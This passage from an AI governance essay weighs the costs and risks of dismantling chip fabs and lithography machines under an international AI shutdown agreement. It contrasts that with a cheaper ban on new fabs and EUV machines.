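Both views imply that dismantling the industry late would achieve much less than dismantling it early. The model's results also differ greatly between 2027 and 2029, which suggests that they depend heavily on its assumptions about timing.

The economic cost would be very large. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* plays it down, saying that consumers would mainly lose AI because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years, but people would still need to replace broken ones. Older fabs could not quickly take over all production of advanced phone and PC chips, and even the 2021 shortage of mostly cheap chips cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion. Compensating owners by buying back even one year's chips at their original price could also cost hundreds of billions of dollars, since Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion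 in a single quarter.

Governments could keep older fabs open to limit the damage, but that would weaken the restriction. SMIC makes AI chips with DUV machines, so removing only EUV machines would not end AI chip production. One reader of *AI 2040* proposed shutting down DUV machines as well, which would return chipmaking to roughly 2005 technology. The reader admitted that this would be politically much harder than an AI shutdown because it would affect all computers.

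Dismantling fabs could also make the end of an agreement more dangerous. The first country to rebuild would compete against rivals whose chips were old and failing, so each country would have a strong reason to start rebuilding early and in secret. Governments might also be unable to reverse the policy if AI turned out to be safer than they had feared, which would increase the risk, raised by Bostrom, of a permanent ban. Forethought's point that governments can easily relax hardware limits later is a much better argument for stopping new construction than for destroying existing fabs.

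A ban on new fabs and additional EUV machines would provide some of the same protection at a lower cost. Existing fabs would keep supplying phones and ordinary computers, and if the agreement collapsed, countries would still need four to five years to build new ones. In the meantime, they could switch existing capacity to AI chips, so the ban would limit the rise in AI chip output but not prevent it.
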